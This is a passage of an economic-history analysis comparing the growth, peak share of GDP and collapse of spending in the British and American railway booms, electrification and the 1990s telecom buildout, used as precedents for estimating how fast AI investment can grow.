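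Part of the difference is timing, since an authorization covers several years of work. But companies never raised much of the money at all. The £132.6 million approved in 1846 exceeds everything that all British railways spent over the next three years, £101.8 million, including on lines approved in other sessions. *The Railway Mania of the 1860s* puts the capital that Parliament had authorized by 1850 at £362.8 million and the capital that shareholders and lenders had actually paid up at £240.3 million, so a third was still only permission. In miles the shortfall was larger. Odlyzko's round figures are 8,000 miles approved during the mania and about 4,000 built by the early 1850s. (The totals for individual sessions add up to over 9,000 miles approved, which would make the completed share smaller still.)

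Authorizations are still useful as an early indicator. They peaked a year before spending, and an observer could have inferred from their collapse in 1847 and 1848 that construction had to shrink.

### What ended the British surge

The new lines cost more than promoters had promised and attracted less traffic. Total railway revenue doubled from £6.1 million in 1845 to £12.7 million in 1850, but the capital invested nearly tripled, and revenue per mile fell by almost a quarter. Dividends on the established railways Campbell studied peaked at 7.2% of the shares' face value in July 1847 and fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. A failed harvest and the banking crisis of 1847 made money scarcer just as companies were asking investors for the most.

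Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about whether investors should have foreseen the disappointing profits. Odlyzko argues that reliable measures of demand were available and showed that there wouldn't be enough traffic to deliver the expected profits. Campbell ran a regression for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, comparing railway shares with those of twenty large companies in other industries. When Campbell allowed only for current dividends and risk, railway shares looked overpriced in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the form of the equation. Once Campbell also allowed for future dividend growth, the overpricing disappeared.

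That is a fair test of whether the market priced established lines consistently, but it has two weaknesses as a defense of the spending. It uses the dividend growth companies later achieved, which investors in 1845 could only guess at. It also leaves out the new companies, which were building much of the track. Shares in a profitable trunk line could be worth their price while the branch lines competing with it were a waste of money. The two accounts don't conflict about how spending changed, and neither gives a reason to think £44 million a year could have continued.

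Spending nevertheless fell more slowly than enthusiasm. Companies still spent £13.1 million in 1850, as much as in 1845, although their shareholders were desperate by then. Odlyzko argues that companies kept building because a half-built railway earned nothing, so it made sense to finish it even for a poor return. This reasoning is strongest for long-lived assets, which include track but not AI chips. Spending fell to £9.7 million in 1852, 78% below the peak but twice its 1843 level.

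### The American boom before 1873

No single series of railroad spending covers the first boom in the United States. Notes to *Miles of Railroad Built for United States*, a dataset from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), direct readers to Albert Fishlow's investment figures for the period before the Civil War and to Melville Ulmer's from 1870, but the boom began between those periods. Miles of new railroad have to fill that gap. They are available for every year from 1831 to 1911 in NBER's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*.

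American railroads added 1,177 miles in 1865, the year the Civil War ended, and 7,379 in 1871, an instantaneous growth rate of 31% a year. Unlike the British rate, this one hardly depends on the starting year. It is 33% counting from 1864 and 30% counting from 1868. Growth was fastest in 1869, at 55%. American building grew for six years, longer than British spending had, but more slowly.

Ulmer (1960) reports in *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"* that U.S. railroads spent $380 million on track, structures and equipment in 1870, $420 million in 1871 and $379 million in 1872. Spending then fell to $262 million in 1873, $148 million in 1874 and $105 million in 1875, 75% below the 1871 peak. The number of miles added each year fell 77% from 1871 to 1875.

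The close match between the two series is limited evidence of their accuracy, because the way Ulmer built the estimates made a resemblance inevitable. Before 1912 Ulmer had samples of company accounts for only about every third year, and filled in the years between using miles of track. When Ulmer tested this method on 1912–1928, where the true figures were known, it missed by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst year, and got the direction of change in spending wrong in seven of sixteen cases. Ulmer expected the method to work better for the early decades, when new lines made up more of the spending, but still regarded annual changes before 1910 as rough approximations. The series is therefore reliable for the broad rise and fall of spending, but not for growth in a single year.

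### The crash of 1873

Most of the money for British railways came from shareholders who had committed it in advance. American companies relied more on bonds, which they had to keep selling as construction went on. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, an essay based on a new history of the period, Ahamed (2026) estimates that bonds financed more than three-quarters of the American boom. Many of the buyers were European. After France and Prussia went to war in 1870, two years of turmoil in European markets reduced demand for American securities. American companies had also been duplicating one another's lines and building through thinly settled country. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of some 350 railroads were paying dividends.

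The banker Jay Cooke had agreed to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million. To keep construction going, he lent the railroad his own bank's funds, including deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. On September 18 the large New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days, and within two years a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

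Construction was already shrinking before the crash that September. NBER's *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*, a quarterly series, shows that railroads laid 2,937 miles in the first half of 1872 and only 1,587 in the first half of 1873, a fall of 46%. Ulmer's spending figures and the annual mileage both peak in 1871. The crash made the decline much worse (track laid in the last quarter of 1873 was 64% below a year earlier) and helped keep building low for years. But money had begun to run short before the panic, and the shortage contributed to Cooke's failure.

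### The boom of the early 1880s

Building revived at the end of the decade and soon passed its old record. Figures in both miles and dollars cover the whole surge, but they differ slightly. The table starts the boom in 1878 on both measures and shows the earlier boom alongside.

| Measure | 1865–1871, miles | 1878–1882, miles | 1878–1881, spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | 55% | 80% | 126% |
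| Average growth from start to peak (instantaneous) | 31% | 37% | 45% |
| The same as annual growth | 36% | 44% | 57% |
| Ramp duration | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Fall after the peak | 77% in 4 years | 74% in 3 years | 66% in 4 years |

The two series differ mostly in 1879, when new mileage rose 80% but Ulmer's estimate of spending rose only 10%. Builders generally pay for track before they open it, so spending should have risen first. The mismatch could come from Ulmer's interpolation or from how mileage was reported. NBER warns in its notes on the miles-built series that some companies may have reported a line only after finishing all of it. Either way, the 126% for 1880 is too unreliable to use as an upper limit, and 37% to 45% is a reasonable range for the average.

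The two measures, miles added and dollars spent, diverge even more later in the decade. Railroads added 12,876 miles in 1887, the most in any year of the series. But Ulmer estimates that they spent only $275 million that year, compared with $440 million in 1881, when they added fewer than 10,000 miles. Spending in 1887 was a modest recovery between the peak in 1881 and another in 1893, when it reached $433 million.

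The early-1880s boom ended without a single defining failure like Cooke's in 1873. Spending slipped in 1882 and had fallen by more than half by 1884. *Long Cycles* (Ulmer, 1954) links the great waves of railroad investment to unusually severe business downturns, and the low point of this wave coincides with the depression that bottomed out in 1885. *The Flow of Money Capital* (Ulmer, 1954) reports that railroads in the 1880s raised about half of their funds from bonds, 40% from new shares and only 2% from retained profits. They were therefore vulnerable to downturns, because they had to slow their spending when outside investors did. Spending fell even more steeply after 1893, by 89% in three years.

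But each collapse was temporary. New mileage in 1882 was 57% above the 1871 peak, and Ahamed estimates that the crash of 1873 set the network back by about five years. Spending rose above what the railroads could sustain, fell by two-thirds or more, and returned to near its previous peak about ten years after that peak.

### From 2% to 6% of GDP

Writers comparing AI with American railroads give very different figures for the railroads' share of the economy, mostly because the figures are for different years.

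| Source | Share of GDP | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ahamed | about 2.5% | average, 1870s and 1880s |
| Ahamed | nearly 5% | peak, early 1870s |
| Fox | 2.4% | average, 1870s and 1880s |
| Fox | approaching 6% | peak, near the start of the 1870s |
| Kedrosky | 6% | "late 1800s" |
| Tunguz | 6.0% | peak, dated to 1870 |

Ahamed opens by comparing AI investment to the railroad boom, when railroad investment was 2% to 3% of GDP. That figure is a twenty-year average that includes the slumps, so it understates the peak, which Ahamed later puts at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP.

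The 6% figure appears mainly in comparisons with AI. The columnist Justin Fox quotes it from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky in an October 2025 article carried by Advisor Perspectives, then rebuilds the series by dividing Ulmer's spending figures by historical GDP estimates from MeasuringWorth. Fox's average of 2.4% agrees with Ahamed's, and his peak is close to 6%. The investor Tunguz lists 6.0% for 1870 in a ranking of American infrastructure projects, citing Ulmer's book by way of an investment firm. The 6% figure therefore traces back to Ulmer's book, which gives spending in dollars but not as a percentage of GDP.

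The remaining gap, between 5% and 6% at the peak, comes mostly from using different GDP figures. Ahamed's $400 million is close to Ulmer's average of $393 million for 1870–1872, and it is just under 5% of GDP if GDP was a little over $8 billion. Ulmer's highest figure, $420 million in 1871, is 6% of a GDP of $7 billion. Tunguz's date makes the fit worse, because Ulmer's $380 million for 1870 is 6.0% of GDP only if GDP was $6.3 billion. An estimate of between 5% and 6% of GDP, around 1871, is about as precise as these figures allow.

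Ulmer counts gross spending, which includes replacing worn-out track and equipment. Subtracting wear reduces the 1871 figure to $358 million, which would lower the 6% to about 5%. Ulmer also excludes land, while Odlyzko's account of British spending includes land and legal fees. Some of the gap between Britain's 7.3% and America's 5% to 6% may therefore come from differences in what is counted.

None of these writers gives a peak share of GDP for the boom of the early 1880s, but Fox's average of 2.4% allows a rough estimate. By Ulmer's figures, railway spending averaged $243 million a year over the two decades. If that was 2.4% of GDP, GDP in the middle of the period was around $10 billion a year, and the $440 million spent in 1881 would have been about 4%.

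For a lasting cap like Davidson's, the 2.4% average is a better guide than the peak, because American railroads never came close to sustaining 5% or 6%. The peak is relevant to how high spending might go for a year or two before falling. Even for that purpose, US GDP is an imperfect measure, because Europeans helped pay for the boom. Their savings let American railroads spend a larger share of national output than American savers alone would have financed, but also made the builders vulnerable to a war in Europe.

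## Electrification

American investors backed electricity early, but the heaviest spending came about forty years later. J. P. Morgan and other bankers put half a million dollars into Thomas Edison's lighting system before it succeeded commercially, according to the encyclopedia article *Electric Power and Light Industry*. Edison began selling electric power in 1882. Motors probably first drove factory machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of American manufacturing's switch from steam to electric power. Yet utilities' annual spending did not peak until 1924, and factories were still adding motors at an increasing rate in 1929. For British railways, the lag between enthusiasm and heavy spending was a year or two.

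### What the utilities spent

Besides the railroad series, Ulmer estimated how much privately owned electric utilities spent each year on plant and equipment, excluding land. Spending rose until 1912, slumped for most of the next seven years, and then rose much faster.

| Year | 1900 | 1904 | 1908 | 1912 | 1915 | 1919 | 1922 | 1924 | 1928 | 1930 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
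| Spending ($ million) | 50 | 91 | 155 | 259 | 124 | 146 | 384 | 792 | 650 | 769 | 129 |

The five measures for the two climbs are:

| Measure | 1900–1912 | 1919–1924 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | 36% | 103% |
| Average growth from start to peak (instantaneous) | 14% | 34% |
| The same as annual growth | 15% | 40% |
| Ramp duration | 12 years | 5 years |
| Peak share of national output | about 0.8% | 0.9% |
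| Fall after the peak | 52% in 3 years | 18% in 4 years |

The 1924 share uses output from *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States*, a series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Gross national product (GNP) counts what a country's residents produce at home and abroad, and is close to GDP. The 1912 share is a rougher estimate at 1929 prices. Output in 1912 was about 61% of its 1929 level, based on Devine's table of real GNP, extended from 1930 back to 1929 with FRED's *Real Gross National Product*. Multiplying that percentage by 1929 output from FRED's *Gross National Product* gives about $64 billion for 1912, compared with utility spending of $494 million at the same prices.

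The same method gives utilities a 0.3% share of output in 1900, although most experts regard annual output estimates before 1909 as unfinished, according to Historical Statistics of the United States. Utilities were therefore a small but not negligible industry at the start of the century. Even at their peak, they took less than a fifth of the share of output that railroads had taken around 1871.

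Growth before the war looks smooth partly because of how Ulmer estimated the annual figures. Before 1920 Ulmer mostly had census totals covering about five years each, and divided the totals for 1902–1912 among individual years by assuming that generating capacity followed a smooth curve between censuses. Ulmer tested the same methods on 1921–1932, for which true annual figures exist. The annual estimates were off by 16% on average, but five-year averages were off by only 2%. The long-run growth rate is thus much more reliable than the growth in any one year. Growth measured between whole census periods, from 1898–1902 to 1908–1912, was 13% a year, close to the 14% in the table.

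The slump after 1912 was probably milder than the annual figures suggest. They show spending falling 43% in 1913, the first year of a new census period, but the five-year totals fell only 16%, from $1,025 million for 1908–1912 to $857 million for 1913–1917. Despite spending less, utilities added 58% more generating capacity in the second period than in the first. One likely reason is that they were replacing steam engines with steam turbines, which cost less per unit of capacity, especially at larger sizes.

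The 34% growth rate of the 1920s depends on starting from 1919, when spending was still close to its wartime low. Measured from the 1912 peak, spending grew only 9% a year to 1924, or 4% after adjusting for construction costs. The record one-year growth of 103%, in 1920, was also mostly a rebound. The 81% rise in 1923 is more impressive, because spending had already passed its prewar peak and utilities added $310 million that year.

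Unlike in the railroad booms, spending then held roughly steady. Utilities spent between $650 million and $792 million every year from 1923 to 1930, or 0.7% to 0.9% of GNP. Spending collapsed only in the Depression, falling 83% between 1930 and 1933. Davidson's assumption that spending reaches a ceiling and stays there fits 1923 to 1930 fairly well, but not the Depression.

### Why factories took so long

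A steam-powered factory typically ran on one engine. Belts and pulleys connected the engine to long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and more belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use.

The first factories to electrify usually replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft serving one group of machines. *Unit drive*, with a separate motor for every machine, removed the shafts. Engineers were already debating it in 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected it to become standard for nearly all large tools. Devine concludes that it became the usual method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

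Devine's figures put electric motors at less than 5% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives a higher share for 1900, 10%, but a similar one for 1930, about 80%. Most of the increase in Devine's series came after 1909, about 25 years after factories first used electric motors.

Factories that converted to electric power gained more from reorganizing production than from saving energy. Energy usually accounted for 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so even a factory that spent 3% of its costs on energy saved less than 1% of its total costs. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, use cranes anywhere in the building and expand one department without disturbing the others.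 In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

To get those gains, a manufacturer needed a different factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to manufacturers finding it unprofitable to replace plants that still worked. Paul David had made the delay famous in 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) revisits his argument for AI. New factories could adopt unit drive from the start, but old ones often just added motors to their existing equipment. Electrification was therefore delayed until manufacturers built new plants.

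Equipment makers and utilities also had to catch up. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Many factories still made their own electricity, which required a power plant that small firms couldn't afford. The price of utility power fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–1917, as large central stations and longer transmission lines spread.

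In the 1920s power was cheap, firms were investing in new plants, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which made labor-saving layouts more attractive. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital combined grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. David and Wright found an acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups. That breadth supports their view that a technology common to all of manufacturing was responsible, though they also attribute part of the acceleration to the labor market.

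### Counting suppliers, or users as well

A modeler using electrification as a precedent has to decide whose spending to count. Spending on power stations and networks is the obvious choice because Ulmer measured it in dollars. But the stations and networks earned money only if customers bought motors and rearranged their buildings, and factories' spending on those changes followed a different pattern over time.

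Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* compiles census figures for the horsepower of factory motors. The average annual increase in horsepower between censuses is a proxy for factory spending. The table shows it alongside Ulmer's figures for utility spending, averaged over the same years and adjusted for construction costs.

| Period | Utility spending per year ($ million, 1929 prices) | Factory motors added per year (thousand horsepower) |
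|---|---|---|
| 1900–1904 | 181 | 208 |
| 1905–1909 | 298 | 613 |
| 1910–1914 | 389 | 762 |
| 1915–1919 | 219 | 1,444 |
| 1920–1925 | 544 | 1,580 |
| 1926–1927 | 715 | 2,031 |
| 1928–1929 | 691 | 2,346 |

The two columns diverge most during the First World War, when utility spending fell 44% from one five-year period to the next while factories nearly doubled the rate at which they added motors. The columns diverge again at the end of the 1920s, when utilities had stopped increasing their spending but factories had not. Both times, someone looking only at utility spending would have concluded that electrification was slowing.

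Utility spending is in dollars and motor additions are in horsepower, so they can't be added directly, but their growth rates can still bound the growth of combined spending. Between the first and last periods in the table, utility spending grew 5% a year and motor additions 9%, both as instantaneous rates. If factories' cost per added horsepower stayed about the same at constant prices, combined spending grew between 5% and 9% a year. Combined spending would also have been higher in 1928–1929 than in 1926–1927 if factories spent more than about $76 per added horsepower on motors, wiring and rebuilding.

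The constant-cost assumption could be wrong in either direction. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Some of the horsepower added in the 1920s therefore came from switching to unit drive rather than from electrifying more production. On the other hand, redesigning a factory around unit drive took much more work per motor than attaching a motor to its old shafts.

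The growth rate and duration depend heavily on what is counted. All the growth rates below are instantaneous and at 1929 prices, so the first two are not quite comparable with the earlier current-dollar figures.

| Spending counted | Period | Average growth | Duration | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities, 1920s climb | 1919–1924 | 34% | 5 years | 5.5-fold |
| Utilities, prewar climb | 1900–1912 | 12% | 12 years | 4.1-fold |
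| Utilities, both climbs | 1900–1924 | 8% | 24 years | 6.8-fold |
| Utilities and factories | 1900–1904 to 1928–1929 | 5–9% | about 27 years, probably still rising | 4- to 11-fold |

The growth rate and the duration have to come from the same row. Combining the first row's 34% growth rate with the last row's 27-year duration would imply that spending multiplied nearly 10,000-fold, when nothing in the record grew more than about 11-fold.

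For a model like Davidson's, the utility rows are the closer match for the growth rate. Spending on FLOP covers the equipment that supplies computation, as a power station supplies electricity, but not what businesses pay to reorganize around AI. The factories' spending matters for how long the growth lasts, because new customers gave utilities a reason to keep building. A model of total investment in AI, including the changes its users make, would need the last row.

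The boundary between suppliers and users is hard to draw. Factories generated the power for 64% of their own motor capacity in 1909 and 36% in 1929, and Ulmer's utility series leaves out those private power plants. Part of the growth in utility spending therefore replaced generators that factories would otherwise have bought, so the series probably overstates how fast total spending on generation grew. Some suppliers also paid users' costs. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

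The cost of redesigning factories is also hard to count. A firm that opened a new plant in 1925 would have needed a building anyway, and unit drive let it build a lighter one. Counting the whole plant as spending on electrification would greatly overstate the total, but counting only motors and wiring would leave out other work that the motors required. Devine found that equipping a plant for unit drive usually cost somewhat more than equipping one for group drive, even after savings on shafts and buildings, which suggests that the extra cost was much smaller than the price of a factory.

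Electrification is most useful to a modeler as evidence of how long growth can last. The utilities' generating capacity grew from 1.2 million kilowatts in 1902 to 24.4 million in 1927, an average continuously compounded rate of 12% a year. It grew at about 9% a year or more between each census and the next, including the intervals that spanned the First World War. Investment can evidently outgrow the economy for decades when each new group of customers takes years to become ready for the technology. A model in which spending surges for five years and then levels off would have missed most of this buildout.

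Electrification is poor evidence about how fast an industry can build when buyers are already waiting, which is what Davidson's 22% is meant to capture. Before the war, utilities had to create part of their market, so their 14% growth reflects how fast customers adopted electricity as much as how fast utilities could build. The 81% jump in 1923 was closer to a rush to meet demand, but it lasted one year and followed a long period of low investment. In the simple arithmetic for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, replacing Davidson's 22% with 14% lengthens the time required from about 12 years to 13.5. Electrification gives little reason to make that change if AI companies already have more orders than they can fill.

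## The telecom and dot-com buildout

American telecom companies in the late 1990s built for traffic they expected within a few years, and much of their capacity went unused for a decade. Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, adds up the capital spending of publicly traded telecom companies. By its widely quoted estimate, annual spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, an instantaneous growth rate of 19%, or 21% a year. Two other series confirm the growth rate but show a slower fall afterward.

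### What telecom companies spent

Brogan (2019), in *U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018*, compiled one of these series for USTelecom, an industry association, mostly from company accounts. It includes cable companies. The other series comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures*, a yearly survey of businesses. Its separate lines for wired, wireless and other telecom companies sum to $80.4 billion for 1999. The same lines in the 2003 edition cover 2000 and 2001, and those in the 2005 edition cover 2002 and 2003. All figures are in billions of dollars.

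| Year | Publicly traded telecom companies | Telecom companies, official survey | Telecom and cable companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 47 | – | – |
| 1996 | – | – | 55.1 |
| 1997 | – | – | 65.0 |
| 1998 | – | – | 71.8 |
| 1999 | – | 80.4 | 91.8 |
| 2000 | 121 | 113.3 | 118.1 |
| 2001 | about 91 | 105.2 | 111.5 |
| 2002 | 49 | 61.4 | 72.0 |
| 2003 | – | 52.4 | 57.0 |

The three series agree closely on the peak but differ more on the fall, where Doms's figures look too low. The official figures were usually about 90% of those for publicly traded companies, probably because some of those companies also invested abroad. But in 2002 the official figure was 25% higher than the one for publicly traded companies. This may be because companies dropped out of the publicly traded group as they went bankrupt, while other owners kept investing in their networks.

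For 2001, Doms found a 25% drop among publicly traded companies and suspected that the official estimate of a 7% drop was too small, given how many firms had announced cuts. Brogan's USTelecom series, compiled much later, shows a 6% drop, though it isn't fully independent of the official figures because USTelecom consults the Census survey as a check. The levels are also close. If the official figures include cable and exclude satellite companies and resellers, as Brogan's do, they are within 9% of the USTelecom series in every year from 1999 to 2003.

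The five measures are as follows. The official survey's average growth is calculated from 1994 because Doms reports the increase in the survey's total from 1994 to 2000, which was 206%.

| Measure | Publicly traded telecom companies | Telecom companies, official survey | Telecom and cable companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | – | 41% | 29% |
| Average growth from start to peak (instantaneous) | 19% | 19% | 19% |
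| The same as annual growth | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Ramp duration | 5 years | 6 years | at least 4 years |
| Peak share of GDP | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Fall after the peak | 60% in 2 years | 54% in 3 years | 52% in 3 years |

The 19% is unusually solid for a historical growth rate. It is nearly the same whether the surge starts in 1994, 1995 or 1996, and the industry was already large, so the rate doesn't reflect growth from a small base. But growth was uneven. Spending by telecom and cable companies rose only 10% in 1998, then 28% in 1999 and 29% in 2000, so measuring from 1998 would give an instantaneous rate of 25%. The economy was also growing quickly, so spending rose more slowly as a share of GDP, from about 0.7% in 1996 to just under 1.2% in 2000, or 13% a year.

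### One percent or 1.2% of GDP

Comparisons with AI usually put the peak of telecom investment at either 1% or 1.2% of GDP. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, gives 1.2% for 2000 and describes it as the peak of the telecom and fiber buildout. US GDP was about $10.3 trillion that year, so 1.2% is about $120 billion. This is close to telecom companies' total capital spending, which included local phone lines, cell towers, buildings and software as well as fiber.

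The 1% is Kedrosky's figure for peak telecom investment, quoted by Advisor Perspectives, which misprints the year as 2020. Rounding and what each figure covers could explain the whole difference. The official survey's $113.3 billion, which excludes cable, is 1.1% of GDP.

A third version is easier to misread. According to ComSoc Techblog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), telecom companies laid fiber at a cost equivalent to about 1% of GDP "over half a decade", which could mean 1% in each year or 1% of one year's GDP in total. The first reading fits all telecom and cable spending, which averaged 0.9% of GDP from 1997 to 2001. The second fits fiber alone, which cost over $100 billion between 1998 and 2000 according to the same article, and puts fiber spending at only about 0.2% of GDP a year.

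Brogan's figures for 1996–2001 add up to $513 billion in the dollars of the time. Prices have nearly doubled since, so this agrees with Aschenbrenner's total of nearly $1 trillion. The spending averaged 0.9% of GDP over those years, which is a better guide to a ceiling than the 0.6% a year found by dividing the inflation-adjusted spending by today's GDP.

### Networks, computers and share prices

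People use "the dot-com boom" for three things that happened together: telecom companies built networks, businesses of all kinds bought computers and software, and the prices of technology shares soared. Only the first two were spending surges, because the money paid for an existing share goes to its previous owner rather than into building anything. High share prices can lead to spending by making it easier for companies to sell new shares or borrow, but they don't measure how much companies spend.

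Business spending on information technology (IT) was much larger than spending on networks. By Doms's figures, American businesses spent $131.5 billion on computers, software and communications equipment in 1990 and $401.6 billion in 2000. Advisor Perspectives, using recent national accounts, puts the peak of IT spending at 4.6% of GDP, in the last quarter of 2000. The table separates the growth in spending from the change in prices, with all figures given as annual rates.

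| | Spending, 1995–2000 | Prices, 1995–2000 | Quantity bought, 1995–2000 | Spending, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 18.5% | −0.5% | 19.1% | −9.6% |
| Computers | 7.1% | −21.0% | 35.6% | −23.4% |
| Communications equipment | 15.5% | −3.4% | 19.6% | −21.1% |
| All IT | 14.2% | −7.8% | 23.8% | −16.6% |

The quantities are adjusted for quality, so a computer that is twice as powerful counts as a larger quantity. In Davidson's terms, the 35.6% growth in computers combines growth in spending with growth in FLOP per dollar. Business spending on computers grew only 7.1% a year, and using the 35.6% figure as the growth rate of spending would count the fall in prices twice.

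The price falls also help explain why businesses bought so much. Doms compared actual purchases with those predicted by the Federal Reserve Board's economic model, which estimates companies' demand for IT equipment at a given cost. From 1994 to 1998 the quantity bought grew 25.2% a year, close to the predicted 24.4%. It grew faster than predicted in 1999 (20.5% against 14.7%), and in 2001 it fell 7.8% when the model predicted a rise of 7.9%. For most of the boom, businesses were responding to cheaper equipment much as they normally would. That makes IT spending weak evidence about how investors behave when they suddenly recognize a technology's promise.

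Dot-com companies contributed little to the rise in IT spending. Venture capital outside health care and biotechnology rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000, an instantaneous rate of about 85% a year. But most companies spend only a few percent of their revenue on IT. Assuming that the start-ups spent 5% of their venture funding on it, Doms attributes to them $2.4 billion of the $53.8 billion rise in IT spending between 1999 and 2000. A second estimate, based on employment, puts their share of the rise from 1995 to 2000 at about 6.5%. Both estimates depend on guesses about how much IT the companies bought, but the conclusion would change only if those guesses were far too low.

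Researchers at the Federal Reserve disagree about another possible cause, the work companies did to stop older software from failing on January 1, 2000. McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, says these preparations and the rise of the internet fueled spending on computers and software. Doms finds the preparations too small to matter much, since spending on them peaked at about $8 billion in 1998, when businesses spent roughly $300 billion on IT. Both agree that communications companies drove the surge in 2000.

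The two surges overlap because telecom companies buy a lot of IT equipment. In 1998, such equipment made up 72% of the communications industry's capital spending. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for most of the increase in the country's IT spending in 2000 and more than two-thirds of the decrease in 2001. Adding the telecom and IT totals would therefore count much of this equipment twice.

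### Why builders expected so much traffic

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone service to competition. New companies entered, hoping to lease lines and equipment from the established local carriers and win their customers. Gasman (2005), writing for the Cato Institute, dates the boom in telecom equipment to the mid-1990s, when deregulation already looked likely. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and attribute it to changes in both regulation and technology, which made forecasts of the market very uncertain. The spending data are consistent with either date, since growth was already strong before 1997 but fastest in 1999 and 2000.

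Deregulation allowed new companies to enter the market, and they based their expectations of how much capacity they would need on a claim about internet traffic. Executives and analysts, including the head of Level 3, one of the largest builders of long-distance fiber networks, repeated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. The claim's original source is hard to trace. Odlyzko, who worked at Bell Labs during the boom, studied the traffic and found that it had doubled about once a year for most of the period.

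After three years, traffic that doubles every year is 8 times as large, while traffic that doubles every 100 days is nearly 2,000 times as large.

Capacity was growing quickly too, partly because engineers learned to send more data through each fiber. A fiber carries data as pulses of light, and until 1996 it carried one stream at a time. Equipment introduced that year sent eight streams at once, each in a different color, for a total of 20 gigabits per second. By 2000 the best systems carried 160 streams and 400 gigabits per second. Meanwhile, the country's fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles to 320,000. If companies had fitted the best equipment everywhere, those two changes would have raised capacity about 45-fold in four years, even with no more fibers per route. Traffic that doubled annually would have grown 16-fold. If it had doubled every 100 days, as claimed, it would have grown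 almost 25,000-fold, and the companies would have been building far too little.

Competition added to the excess. A fiber network is more valuable the more places it connects, so companies that entered the market tended to build large networks, and each hoped to finish before its rivals. The number of nationwide fiber networks rose from four in 1990 to ten in 2000. Chicago had about five long-distance carriers in 1990 and twenty by the end of the boom. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Gerena quotes a consultant who couldn't drive down a major street in Washington, D.C., without meeting a trench, because companies kept laying fiber beside each other's. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

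Many telecom builders thought they faced the nearly unlimited demand that Davidson assumes in the 22% estimate, so their record is a useful check on it. Total spending grew at an average of only 19%, but that average includes established local phone companies, which had less reason to rush. Long-distance fiber companies increased their spending by the largest percentage of any group in Doms's data.

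### Borrowed money

Most new networks didn't earn enough to cover their construction, so the builders needed outside money, which was easy to raise for a time. A co-founder of Level 3 recalled banks and stock investors throwing money at the company, which was spending about $110 million a week on its network. At that rate it would spend $5.7 billion in a year, or about 5% of what all American telecom and cable companies spent in 2000. Noam (2006) puts the debt the industry built up worldwide at over $1 trillion.

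Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent customers money to buy their products, an arrangement called *vendor finance*. The maker could report a sale immediately, and the customer could keep building with less money from banks or bondholders. But if the customer failed, the maker lost both the loan and future orders. Vendor finance also makes capital spending harder to interpret, because a switch bought on credit from its manufacturer counts fully toward that year's spending even if the buyer never pays for it.

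Telecom companies borrowed to spend ahead of their revenue, as American railroads had done and as AI companies were increasingly doing by 2026. Telecom companies' debt payments were due on schedule, no matter how slowly traffic grew. Twenty-three of the companies went bankrupt, ending with WorldCom in 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

### The unused fiber

A widely repeated figure from 2002 is that companies were using only 2.7% of their fiber-optic lines. Because fibers were a small part of the cost, this doesn't mean that 97% of the investment was wasted.

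Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a new fiber route. Adding more fibers while the trench is open costs little compared with digging again later, so companies laid many more than they needed at first. They put tens of millions of miles of fiber in the ground along routes that totaled only 320,000 miles in 2000, so a typical route held dozens of fibers. A company that laid a 144-fiber cable and connected four of the fibers to equipment would be using 2.8% of its fiber, but a four-fiber cable would have needed the same trench.

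The new multi-color equipment further lowered the percentage of fiber in use, because a company could meet rising demand by upgrading the fibers it already used. For these reasons, Doms argues that low use doesn't show the builders were irrational to install so much fiber. The percentage also covers only fiber, which cost over $100 billion between 1998 and 2000, a little more than a third of telecom and cable spending in those years. The rest went to things like cell towers and local lines.

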